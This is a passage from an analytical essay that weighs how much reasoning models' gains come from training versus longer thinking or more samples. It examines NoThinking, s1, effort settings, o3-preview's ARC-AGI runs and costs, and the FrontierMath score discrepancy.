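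The benefit of longer thinking also depends on what the model was trained on. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested two fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on greatest common divisor problems, one trained on such problems and the other on a different kind. On questions with longer chains of thought, the version trained on such problems scored 38.4%, the original model 27.2% and the other version 20.8%. On questions with shorter chains, the version trained on different problems was only about one point behind the original model. The paper concludes that longer thinking can do harm when training hasn't covered the task. The evidence is thin because the questions that drew long chains were also harder.

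### Skipping the thinking

Another way to isolate the effect of training is to keep a reasoning model's weights but remove its long chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. The model normally thinks inside a marked block and then writes out a solution. The paper's NoThinking method fills the block in advance with a sentence saying that the thinking is finished, so the model goes straight to the solution. The model still does some reasoning, because the solution works through the problem step by step.

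With no limit on length, NoThinking used between a fifth and a half as many tokens as ordinary thinking. On two sets of formal theorems, where a computer checks each proof, it did about as well as ordinary thinking while using less than a third of the tokens. Both did much better than Qwen-32B-Instruct, a chat model with the same architecture. This favors the training explanation, because NoThinking kept an advantage over the chat model without the long chain. On the other benchmarks, in math and programming, NoThinking scored below ordinary thinking when each had one attempt, which shows that the long chain helped there.

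The researchers then gave both methods the same token limit and made the model answer when it reached the limit. On the 2023 AMC, a high school competition easier than the AIME, NoThinking scored 51.3% with a limit of about 700 tokens, while thinking scored 28.9%. NoThinking generally stayed ahead up to about 3,000 tokens. At around 3,500, thinking did better with a single attempt, but NoThinking did better when a problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was correct.

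The lower AMC score partly reflects cutting the model off, since 700 tokens are rarely enough for it to finish thinking. With enough tokens, the long chain scores higher on single attempts, so the AMC result doesn't establish that long thinking wastes tokens. It does show that the trained model can use a small budget well if it plans for one, which supports crediting training with a real gain at equal tokens.

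NoThinking and thinking scored nearly the same when the answer was chosen by a vote over several attempts. At 3,500 tokens per attempt, NoThinking scored 46.7% on the 2024 AIME and thinking scored 43.3%, a difference of one question.

Ma and colleagues couldn't test o1 because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders write into its hidden chain of thought. Their main model learned by imitating R1 and didn't go through R1's reinforcement learning. The balance between training and longer thinking could be different for a model that did.

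### A thousand examples

If reasoning training mainly unlocks the use of long chains of thought, a small amount of it might be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with worked chains of thought, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. To make the model think longer, they removed the marker that ended its reasoning and added "Wait," a trick that Zavidnyi and colleagues later used.

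| | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 50.0% |
| With forced longer thinking as well | 56.7% |

For comparison, o1-preview scored 44.6%. Fine-tuning gained seven of the 30 questions, and "Wait" gained two more.

The table's 23-point gain from the first step reflects both training and longer thinking, because the 1,000 examples changed the model's weights and also taught it to write long chains. The 7 points from the second step are therefore not the whole effect of longer thinking. A comparison with the original chat model is more informative. That model did not catch up when the researchers let it vote over many answers. Extra tokens helped little before the fine-tuning and a good deal after it, as we would expect if training and longer thinking interact.

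A thousand examples are also too few to teach a model much new mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason in pre-training and that fine-tuning activated this ability. On that view, fine-tuning made long chains of thought useful, even though it added little knowledge and took very little compute.

The value of forced thinking is more doubtful. The gains from adding "Wait" flattened out after a few repetitions. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Guojun Wu, 2025) argues that most of the upward slope in such experiments comes from lower scores at short lengths, where a limit cuts the model off. Models such as R1, which learned to lengthen their chains of thought during reinforcement learning, surpassed their earlier peak as they thought for longer.

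Wu's criticism could apply to other measurements of the return to thinking, including Ord's. If small thinking budgets cut off some of Claude's reasoning, the line through its scores would be too steep and would overstate the gain from longer output. The risk is smaller than in s1 because the point with the shortest output on a line like Ord's can come from Claude 3.7 with thinking off, when it finishes its answers normally.

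A longer chain isn't always better. *Concise-9B* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-9B with a version trained to reason more briefly. On hard problems, the concise version did better with limits of 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, the two were level at 32,000, and the original did better with no limit. Yet when the original model gave one correct and one incorrect answer to the same hard problem, the correct answer came from the shorter chain 60% of the time. A higher limit seems to help mainly by letting the model finish when a problem needs a long chain.

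### Changing the effort and keeping the weights

Most models from 2025 and 2026 have an effort setting, and some let users turn reasoning off, so it is easy to vary the amount of thinking without changing the weights. In tests, some thinking gives a large gain over none, and additional thinking gives a much smaller one.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested several models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 61.2% with reasoning off, 73.4% at low effort and 73.9% at medium effort. Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less, going from 68.1% with reasoning off to 70.2% at medium effort, and low effort gave it no improvement at all. (The Claude figures come from a somewhat smaller set of questions.)

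GPT-5.4 made its jump with very few reasoning tokens, averaging 590 per question at medium effort and, judging from the reported increases between settings, fewer than 250 at low effort. The medium setting allowed eight times as many reasoning tokens as the low one, but the models left most of them unused, so the small gain from low to medium is weak evidence of what eight times as much thinking would do.

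This supports crediting the gain to test-time compute, but less strongly than it first appears to. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 did no better than some chat models in the same test, including Mistral Large at 61.5% and Llama 4 Maverick at 63.6%. With reasoning on, it scored about 10 points higher than both. But the prompt in these runs asked for only the letter of the answer, so a model with reasoning off had almost no room to work anything out. GPT-4o, in its comparisons with o1, could write a few hundred tokens of reasoning. Part of GPT-5.4's 12-point jump therefore comes from the kind of reasoning GPT-4o was already doing. Preet and colleagues found that asking eight chat models to reason before answering raised their average score by 4 to 5 points.

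Extra thinking can help more on harder questions. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran 11 models at several effort levels on 820 problems that require a combination of skills, such as tracking several constraints at once. They report ability on a scale that adjusts for each problem's difficulty, and the tested models and settings span about 3 units. Going from low to high effort added 0.6 to 0.9 units for the six models that benefited most, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored about one unit lower with thinking off than at medium effort. The gain nearly vanished at the top of the effort range, where GPT-5.4 Pro improved by only 0.012 units between its two highest settings, well within the margin of error.

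These experiments hold the weights constant, so the gains can only come from how the models use compute on each question. But all of the models that gained from a higher setting had already gone through reasoning training, so the experiments cover only the bottom row of the table of four combinations. Like Ord's 28 points, they measure how much a model gains from longer thinking once it has learned how to do it. They don't measure how much a chat model would gain from the same tokens.

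The split between training and longer thinking depends on which reasoning budgets a tester compares. GPT-5.4's score on multiple-choice questions rises by 12.7 points from no reasoning to medium effort, but by 0.6 points from low to medium effort.

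## What did o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI measure?

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 with two very different amounts of compute, without changing the model's weights. At OpenAI's direction, it took 6 samples per task in one run and 1,024 in the other. In each puzzle, a model usually sees about three pairs of example grids as text, with a digit for each color, and may submit two answers per test grid. ARC Prize used the 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 semi-private tasks, which are unpublished but were sent to AI companies' servers in earlier tests.

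| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 |
| Public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 |
| Public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 |

The last column divides the total tokens by the number of tasks and samples.

The semi-private tasks are a better test than the public ones, whose solutions are on GitHub and may have been in language models' training data. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* also reports signs that the public set is easier. For example, the program that won the first ARC competition in 2020 solved 39% of the public tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones.

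### What the extra samples added

On the semi-private tasks, each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs. The chains of thought in the larger run were therefore no longer than in the smaller one, and the 11.8-point gain came from taking more samples of the same model. The larger run used 170 times as many tokens (ARC Prize puts the ratio of compute at about 172), so:

gain per tenfold increase in compute = 11.8 ÷ log₁₀(170) ≈ 5.3 points

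That is close to the 5 points per tenfold increase in compute that o1 gained from voting on AIME. The extra samples cut o3-preview's error rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, but required 170 times the compute.

ARC Prize doesn't say how the 1,024 samples were reduced to two answers. Interconnects and the essay *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* both assume a majority vote. ARC Prize reports no score for a single sample. If the rate of 5.3 points per tenfold increase in samples also held between one sample and six, a single sample would have scored about 72%. The true figure may be lower, because the first few votes usually help the most.

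The 8.7-point gain on the public tasks is harder to interpret. The average sample was half as long in the larger run as in the smaller one, so the larger run used only 86 times as many tokens, not 172. Either something besides the number of samples changed or one of the token counts is wrong, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the discrepancy. The gain therefore can't be attributed to extra sampling alone.

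The labels "low" and "high" in ARC Prize's tables can also mislead. For o3-preview, they refer to the number of samples (6 for low and 1,024 for high), but for o1 and the released o3, they refer to reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, OpenAI's instructions for o3-preview set the number of samples separately from the reasoning effort.

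### How precise are the scores?

With only 100 tasks, chance has a noticeable effect on the scores. If each task is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of tasks. This gives 4.3 points for the 75.7% score and 3.3 points for the 87.5% score, or 95% margins of about 8 and 6 points. (The scores aren't whole numbers because some tasks have more than one test grid.)

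Because both runs used the same tasks, the gain can be estimated somewhat more precisely than the two margins suggest. If 12 tasks went from wrong to right and none went the other way, the standard error of the gain would be about 3.2 points. The true gain could plausibly be from 5 to 18 points, or from 2.5 to 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. If some tasks went from right to wrong, the range would be wider. So the test gives good evidence that more samples helped, but only a rough idea of how much. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* likewise argues that 100 tasks are too few for strong conclusions and calls for a larger test set.

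### What the test cost

ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates twice, although the token counts stayed the same. Each estimate uses the price of a different OpenAI model.

| Date of estimate | Borrowed price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $60 (o1) | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 (o1-pro) | $200 | about $34,000 |
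| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $26 | $4,560 |

The January figures come from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). In the March row, the $200 is ARC Prize's figure, and the other two amounts follow from it and the token counts. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported a slightly lower figure for the larger run at the time.

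ARC Prize's current cost for the 6-sample run on the public tasks, $66,772 or $167 per task, appears to be wrong. The run used 111 million tokens, which would cost about $8,900, or $22 per task, at $80 per million. The $66,772 is probably left over from the March revision, since it is almost exactly ten times the $6,677 that ARC Prize originally listed. The other three costs in the current table match their token counts.

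Whether the 6-sample result met the leaderboard's limit of $10,000 for all 500 tasks depends on which price is used. The two 6-sample runs together cost about $8,700 at o1's price and about $11,600 at o3-pro's.

Both runs cost more per task than paying a person. ARC Prize says it paid people roughly $5 per task, and two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. The cost of such scores later fell sharply. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per task in December 2025.

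### From 5% to 75.7%

Most of the rise since GPT-4o had already happened by the 6-sample run, and that run was itself expensive. It used about 335,000 tokens per task, 15 times as many as o1 at high effort. This table shows the scores on the semi-private tasks and what changed at each step:

| System | Score | Tokens per task | Gain over previous row | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | not reported | | |
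| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | 15.5 points | model, longer chains |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 | 10.5 points | longer chains |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | 4 points | longer chains |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 | 40.7 points | model, ARC training, longer chains, more samples |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million | 11.8 points | more samples |

Three of these steps change only the model's test-time compute. Together they add 26 of the 82.5 points between GPT-4o and the top score, or about a third. The other two steps, including the largest, combine a new model with more compute.

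Longer reasoning chains raised o1's score by 14.5 points for about three times as many tokens, equivalent to 29 points per tenfold increase. This is more than five times the rate for o3-preview's extra samples. Part of the difference is because o3-preview was already near the top of the scale, but the gap remains when measured in odds. A tenfold increase in chain length multiplied o1's odds of a correct answer by about 4.4, while a tenfold increase in samples multiplied o3-preview's by about 1.4. On these puzzles, longer reasoning seems to have been a much better use of compute than more samples, at least over the range that ARC Prize tested.

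These rates allow a rough estimate of how much of the 40.7-point step might come from compute. If o1 could write chains of 56,000 tokens, like o3-preview's, its score would rise from 35% to about 47% at 29 points per tenfold increase, or to about 42% at the slower rate between its medium and high settings. Six samples might add another 4 points, bringing the total to between 46% and 51%. Interconnects quotes a list by Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, that puts o1 pro at about 50%, so the estimate is at least plausible. That would leave 25 to 30 points for the new model and its ARC training.

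Another method gives a much smaller remainder. On a chart of score against total compute, a straight line through o1's low and high scores reaches about 69% at 335,000 tokens, only 6 points below o3-preview. But this treats six chains of 56,000 tokens as one chain of 335,000, and o1's gains were already slowing by 22,000. The first estimate seems more realistic, but both estimates extend o1's results well beyond the tested range, and nobody tested o1 and o3-preview at the same budget.

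The new model could also be better because OpenAI increased reinforcement learning tenfold from o1 to o3, although Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* applies that figure to the released o3, and the amount for o3-preview is unknown. Interconnects suspected that o3 also used a larger base model. If so, each o3 token took more compute than an o1 token, and the token counts understate the difference in compute.

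### Training on ARC tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 300 of the 400 tasks in the public training set, which was allowed. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) explains that the training tasks exist to teach the format and the basic concepts a solver needs, such as objects and counting. Every task follows a different rule, so the model couldn't have scored 75.7% by memorizing the training answers.

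Training on ARC data could still have helped o3-preview a good deal. When ARC Prize published the results, it had not tested a version trained without that data, and OpenAI had given no further details. GPT-4o and o1 were general-purpose models tested with a standard prompt, so some of o3-preview's lead over them may reflect its familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

That familiarity could help a model read the grids. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* took 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved on the first try and enlarged the grids while keeping the rules the same. The model then solved only 8. So an ARC score depends partly on how well a model keeps track of a large grid written out as text. Practice on 300 tasks or a long chain of thought might improve that skill without making the model better at discovering rules.

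Training on ARC-like data made a large difference for some smaller systems. Chollet and colleagues report that the winning team in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% on the private tasks with a language model trained on many variations of ARC puzzles. No similar system scored above 11% without further training on the examples in each test task. This comparison probably overstates the effect for o3-preview, because nothing suggests that OpenAI updated the model's weights during the test.

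### Why the released o3 doesn't settle the question

OpenAI didn't directly train the o3 that it released in April 2025 on ARC tasks. ARC Prize tested it at three levels of reasoning effort, along with o4-mini:

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41% | 53% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 42% | 58.7% |

The high-effort scores come from a later test. In the first attempt, ARC Prize received answers from o3 for only 37 of the 100 tasks, mostly because requests timed out. o3 got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned that the easier tasks tended to finish first. The later score of 60.8% suggests that the warning was justified. Missing answers also affect o3's medium-effort score, but less so, because there were only seven, which ARC Prize counted as wrong.

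Higher effort raised o3's score by about 20 points and o4-mini's by about 38, with the weights unchanged. But spending more did not always help. At high effort, o3-pro cost $4.16 per task, about eight times as much as o3, and scored 59.3%, slightly below o3, a difference well within the margin of error.

The released o3 scored 15 points lower than o3-preview did with 6 samples. Training o3-preview on ARC may explain some of that gap, but so may the released model's image input, product tuning and lower limit on test-time compute. The released model may also have seen ARC tasks on the web, so its score doesn't show how o3-preview would have done with no exposure to them.

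The released o3 had neither the ARC training nor the 1,024 samples, but it still scored 56 points higher than GPT-4o, so neither was necessary for most of the rise.

### Could GPT-4 have reached the same score with more compute?

François Chollet, who created the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, wrote in the ARC Prize announcement, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." His next sentence is about training larger models on more data, and earlier models' scores support his claim for that kind of compute. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% after four years of larger training runs and other improvements.

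Test-time compute is a different matter. In June 2024, six months before the o3 test, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used GPT-4o to solve 42% of the public tasks and 43% of the semi-private ones. With a standard prompt and a single attempt, GPT-4o had scored 9% and 5%. Greenblatt left the model's weights alone and built a search procedure around it:

1. A detailed prompt showed GPT-4o the example grids and asked for a Python program that would turn each input into its output.
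2. The model wrote thousands of programs for each task. (ARC Prize gives the number as 2,048, while Redwood's own figure is about 5,000.)
3. A computer ran every program on the example inputs and compared the results with the example outputs.
4. GPT-4o tried to fix the most promising programs that had failed.
5. The system chose among the programs according to how well they did on the examples, and ran the chosen ones on the test grid to produce its answers.

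Step 3 gives GPT-4o a verifier, so a correct program can be chosen even if it is far too rare to win a vote. A program can pass the check by fitting three examples and still fail on the test grid, but the check takes almost no compute and doesn't require knowing the answer.

Checking candidate programs against a puzzle's examples is effective even without a language model. Chollet and colleagues note that the entries to the 2020 competition could together solve 49% of the private tasks. Most of these entries used brute-force search, which combined simple grid operations that people had written by hand and kept the combinations that fit the examples. Greenblatt's score therefore depends heavily on checking, and ARC puzzles are unusually well suited to it.

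Better prompts also contributed to the 38-point rise. Chollet and colleagues say the method needs "significant prompt engineering efforts" to work well, whereas ARC Prize gave GPT-4o only a basic prompt in the 5% test. The rise thus combines the effects of better prompts, writing programs instead of grids, thousands of samples, automatic checking and repairs. It reflects what someone who knows the benchmark well can get from GPT-4o, which is more than the model can do on its own with a lot of compute.

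Greenblatt's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of programs. Chollet and colleagues estimate that such a method would need roughly 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which would cost several million dollars for 100 tasks. By that estimate, a chat model from the GPT-4 family could almost match o3-preview's best score if someone spent enough. Even at a tenth of a cent per program, 100 tasks would cost $10 million, compared with $456,000 for o3-preview at o3-pro's price.

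The estimate assumes that the score keeps rising by about 9 points for each tenfold increase in programs, starting from 43% with 2,048 programs and continuing for almost five more tenfold increases. The gains could easily shrink before then, because GPT-4o may almost never write a correct program for the hardest tasks, and wrong programs that happen to fit the examples would also become more common. Chollet's claim is therefore reasonable for what was practical in 2024, but there is no proof that it holds however much test-time compute is used. The claim also refers to GPT-4, which scored about 2%, and nobody has shown how much Greenblatt's method would have raised that older model's score.

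A later entry by Jeremy Berman came closer to o3-preview's score. It reached 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024). Berman's post *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* says he used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, with a search method he calls evolutionary test-time compute. The same model had scored 14% with the standard prompt. Both Greenblatt's and Berman's systems beat o1 at high effort.

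Berman's entry had to meet the same $10,000 limit as o3-preview's 6-sample run, so their scores allow a rough comparison at equal cost. o3-preview led by 22 points, much less than its 71-point lead over GPT-4o. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on the 22-point lead is about 13 points. Each system had an advantage, since Berman designed his method specifically for ARC and o3-preview, though it used a simple prompt, had trained on ARC tasks.

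### Was o3-preview searching?

Chollet also offered an explanation of how o3-preview worked, which he said was speculation. He suggested that it searches through many possible chains of thought while working on a task, abandons unpromising ones, and uses a second model to judge which look best. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which explores many possible sequences of moves. On this account, o3's chains of thought act as programs in ordinary language, and the model can combine ideas in new ways instead of repeating patterns from its training.

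He thought such a search would explain why a single task could take tens of millions of tokens. The sample counts offer a simpler explanation, since 1,024 chains of 56,000 tokens come to 57 million. A chain of 56,000 tokens is long but well within what one continuous pass can produce. Interconnects made the same calculation and concluded that only hearsay supported a tree search. A search is still possible, however, because each 56,000-token sample could include several branches that OpenAI counted together.

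Statements by an OpenAI researcher support the simpler account. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that Nat McAleese described the o-series as still "just" large language models and attributed o3's improvement over o1 to more reinforcement learning. Before the o3 test, Nathan Lambert had argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) that o1 needed no search at test time. In his view, search takes place only during reinforcement learning, and the finished model writes one long chain of thought.

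Lambert also described how OpenAI could have made its launch chart for o1 without being able to control the model's compute. OpenAI could have sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. Like Chollet's account, this is a guess about OpenAI's method, but it shows that a rising curve doesn't require a search algorithm.

McAleese described the model but didn't say how OpenAI chose among the 1,024 samples. If it used a simple vote, the 5.7 billion tokens cover nearly all the computation. If a separate model judged the samples, that total may leave out the judging model's work, and the 11.8-point gain would then have taken more computation than the token count suggests.

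## How much better was o3 than o1 at the same budget?

ARC Prize never tested o1 and o3-preview with the same compute, but OpenAI did compare o1 with the released version of o3, plotting score against cost for both on the AIME and GPQA Diamond in its April 2025 launch post. It says o3's curve on the 2025 AIME "strictly improves" over o1's, meaning o3 scores higher at any given cost. It makes the same claim for o4-mini over o3-mini.

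This gives the direction of the difference but not its size, and it concerns cost rather than compute. o3 launched at $40 per million output tokens, while o1 cost $60. If OpenAI's cost axis follows these prices, a dollar bought 1.5 times as many tokens from o3. Ord reads o1's launch chart as showing a gain of 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the lower price alone would add about 5 points.

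### What three times the tokens is worth

Ord compared the two models by tokens instead, using another of OpenAI's charts. He found that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. If a token takes the same amount of compute in both models, the compute gap at equal score is 3. The score gap at equal compute, again at 30 points per tenfold increase, is:

score gap = 30 × log₁₀(3) ≈ 14 points

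That applies only in the middle of the scale. Ord reads o1's chart as showing that a hundredfold increase in compute raises accuracy from 20% to 80%, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16. If accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, a tenfold increase multiplies the odds by 4, and a threefold increase by about 1.9. A threefold increase would therefore raise a model from 50% to 66%, but from 80% to only about 89%.

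The scores that OpenAI advertised are not at equal compute, because it ran the models at high reasoning effort and did not match their token counts. Helicone's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, a guide for software developers, lists them side by side:

| | o1 | o3 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.3% | 91.6% | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 88.9% | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 83.3% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
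| Codeforces rating | 1891 | 2706 | 2073 | 2719 |

The same S-shaped curve can convert the gaps in AIME scores into equivalent amounts of compute. o3's lead over o1 is equivalent to using about 9 times as much compute on the 2024 exam and about 3.4 times as much on the 2025 exam. If o1 needs three times as many tokens to match o3, as Ord estimates, longer thinking contributed another factor of 3 on the 2024 exam and almost nothing on the 2025 exam.

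That disagreement reflects the exams more than the models. With one fewer correct answer out of 30 on the 2024 exam, o3's lead would fall from the equivalent of 9 times the compute to about 5 times. The 2025 figure for o1 is also slightly suspicious because it exactly matches the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for o1 on AIME in December 2024, before the 2025 exam took place, though this could be a coincidence.

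### The small models on olympiad problems

The small models provide a comparison with measured token use and many more questions. According to OpenAI, o3-mini at low effort performs about as well in math as o1-mini, and at medium effort about as well as the full o1. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, tested whether o3-mini's advantage over o1-mini came from longer chains of thought.

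One study tested GPT-4o, o1-mini, and o3-mini at medium and high effort on the 4,428 Omni-MATH problems. GPT-4o scored between 20% and 30% in each area of math, and o1-mini between 40% and 60%. At medium effort, o3-mini scored at least 50% in every area and did better than o1-mini while using almost the same number of reasoning tokens. This is good evidence that OpenAI had improved the model itself, unless o3-mini does much more computation per token. OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's size.

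High effort raised o3-mini's accuracy by only about 4 points on average but more than doubled its reasoning tokens. That is at most 13 points per tenfold increase in tokens (4 ÷ log₁₀ 2), less than half the rate Ord read from o1's AIME chart. The model also spent the additional tokens on problems it could already solve at medium effort.

Even the 4 points may overstate the benefit of longer thinking. Ballon and colleagues limited o1-mini and medium-effort o3-mini to 25,000 tokens per problem but allowed high-effort o3-mini 100,000. If the lower limit cut off some medium-effort answers, part of the gain came from letting the model finish them.

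The study also found that longer chains were less likely to end in a correct answer. After adjusting for the problem's difficulty and area of math, each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort. The extra reasoning may not have caused the drop, because a model may keep going when it is stuck, and the analysis's four difficulty levels can't capture everything that makes a problem hard for a particular model.

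Ballon and colleagues attribute the smaller drop at high effort mainly to the model using more tokens on everything, so it isn't a sign of more efficient reasoning either. If every chain becomes 2.4 times as long, the same fall in accuracy is spread over 2.4 times as many tokens, and 1.96 divided by 2.4 is about 0.81.

An automated judge graded the answers. In earlier tests, it agreed with GPT-4o's grading about 92% of the time, so its errors could be larger than the 4-point gain from high effort, but many of them should cancel out because the same judge graded both settings.

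### Programming without the hand-built selection

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that early versions of o3 scored higher on programming problems than o1-ioi, the version of o1 that relied on a hand-built procedure for choosing among thousands of programs. The o3 versions did not use that procedure.

| | Codeforces rating | IOI score, 50 submissions per problem |
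|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi with full selection | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

With its 510-point Codeforces lead, o3 would be expected to finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95% of the time. It also scored high enough for a gold medal at the IOI, in a test OpenAI ran after the contest under the official rules.

o3 still used a lot of parallel compute at the IOI. It wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most test-time compute. This was only about a tenth as many programs as o1-ioi wrote, or less if o1-ioi's 10,000 were for each subtask. But OpenAI doesn't report the length of the chains. If o3's were ten times as long as o1-ioi's, the two systems may have used similar amounts of compute.

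Choosing the programs that took the most compute is a surprising rule, given that longer chains went with lower accuracy on Omni-MATH. But Ballon and colleagues compared chains from different problems, whereas OpenAI ranked attempts at the same problem. Longer attempts may also have included more checking. For some problems, o3 wrote a slow but simple program, ran it on small inputs, and compared the results with those of its faster solution. In its chain of thought, o3 thus did some of the work that o1-ioi's designers had done by hand. OpenAI doesn't report a score for 50 programs chosen at random, so it isn't clear whether the rule helped.

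At least part of o3's lead must come from writing better programs, through better training, longer chains of thought or both. Even with 10,000 submissions per problem, which is close to perfect selection from its programs, o1-ioi scored 33 points less than o3 did with 50. Better selection alone would therefore not have closed the gap.

OpenAI also found a large gain on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, without using a special selection strategy. An early o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1, whereas o1 had scored only 8.6 points higher than o1-preview. OpenAI attributes the gain to much more training compute, but without token counts, we can't tell how much of it came from training and how much from longer thinking.

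### Why FrontierMath gave 25% and then 10%

o3's FrontierMath scores show how much the test setup can affect a result. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it reported a score slightly above 25%, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10% (Dataconomy, 2025).

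The 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 25% score was on 180 problems and the 10% score on 290, so the standard error of the difference is under 4 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more test-time compute, a more powerful scaffold or a different set of problems. The released o3 was also a different model.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings," which directly supports the compute explanation. Dataconomy notes that OpenAI's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's 10%. If that score came from the same model with less compute, compute alone could account for the difference, but it is unclear exactly how the two settings differed.

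Epoch AI's test also had a fairly tight budget. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. The limit is now one million tokens per problem, including input, so o3 probably had about 100,000. That is less than twice the 56,000 tokens o3-preview averaged per sample on ARC-AGI.

Repeated sampling could also have contributed, but its benefit on FrontierMath is limited. Epoch AI later measured GPT-5's pass@k on the benchmark with up to 32 runs. The gains shrank with more runs, and Epoch concluded that pass@k would level off below 50%. Accuracy would be lower without a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answers.

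A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools, such as the ability to run code. Results for o3-mini suggest that the scaffold could matter a lot. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score for o3-mini at high effort, over 32% on the first attempt with a Python tool, with the 11% that Epoch got using its own scaffold. Because OpenAI's score is for first attempts, without voting or taking the best of several tries, the difference more likely comes from the scaffold, the length of the chains of thought or the choice of problems.

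Python can also make a large difference on easier math. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME with Python and 88.9% without it. That gain is about as large as o3's lead over o1 on the exam. But Epoch's scaffold also lets the model run Python, so a difference on FrontierMath would have to come from how each scaffold uses Python.

The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap between 10% and 25%. A 10% score on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the larger set includes all 180 problems in OpenAI's test, o3 got at most 29 of those 180 right, or 16%, which is still well short of 25%.

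Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released o3 to be cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. This could have lowered its score on very hard math. The matching lower score from December suggests the effect may have been small, but only if that score came from o3-preview under conditions similar to Epoch's.

OpenAI's relationship to the benchmark also raised suspicions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to the solutions, except for a holdout set. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and such training wouldn't fully explain the drop to 10% unless the released model had somehow benefited less from it.

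All of these scores come from an older version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The errors make the 2025 scores less reliable as measures of ability, but they affected both OpenAI's and Epoch's tests, so they are unlikely to have caused most of the gap.

In OpenAI's test, o3 scored about 23 points above the 2% that earlier models had reached, but in Epoch's it scored only about 8 points above. Roughly two-thirds of the advertised gain was therefore missing from Epoch's result. No published test changes the compute, scaffold, problems and model one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

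### How much is more reinforcement learning worth?

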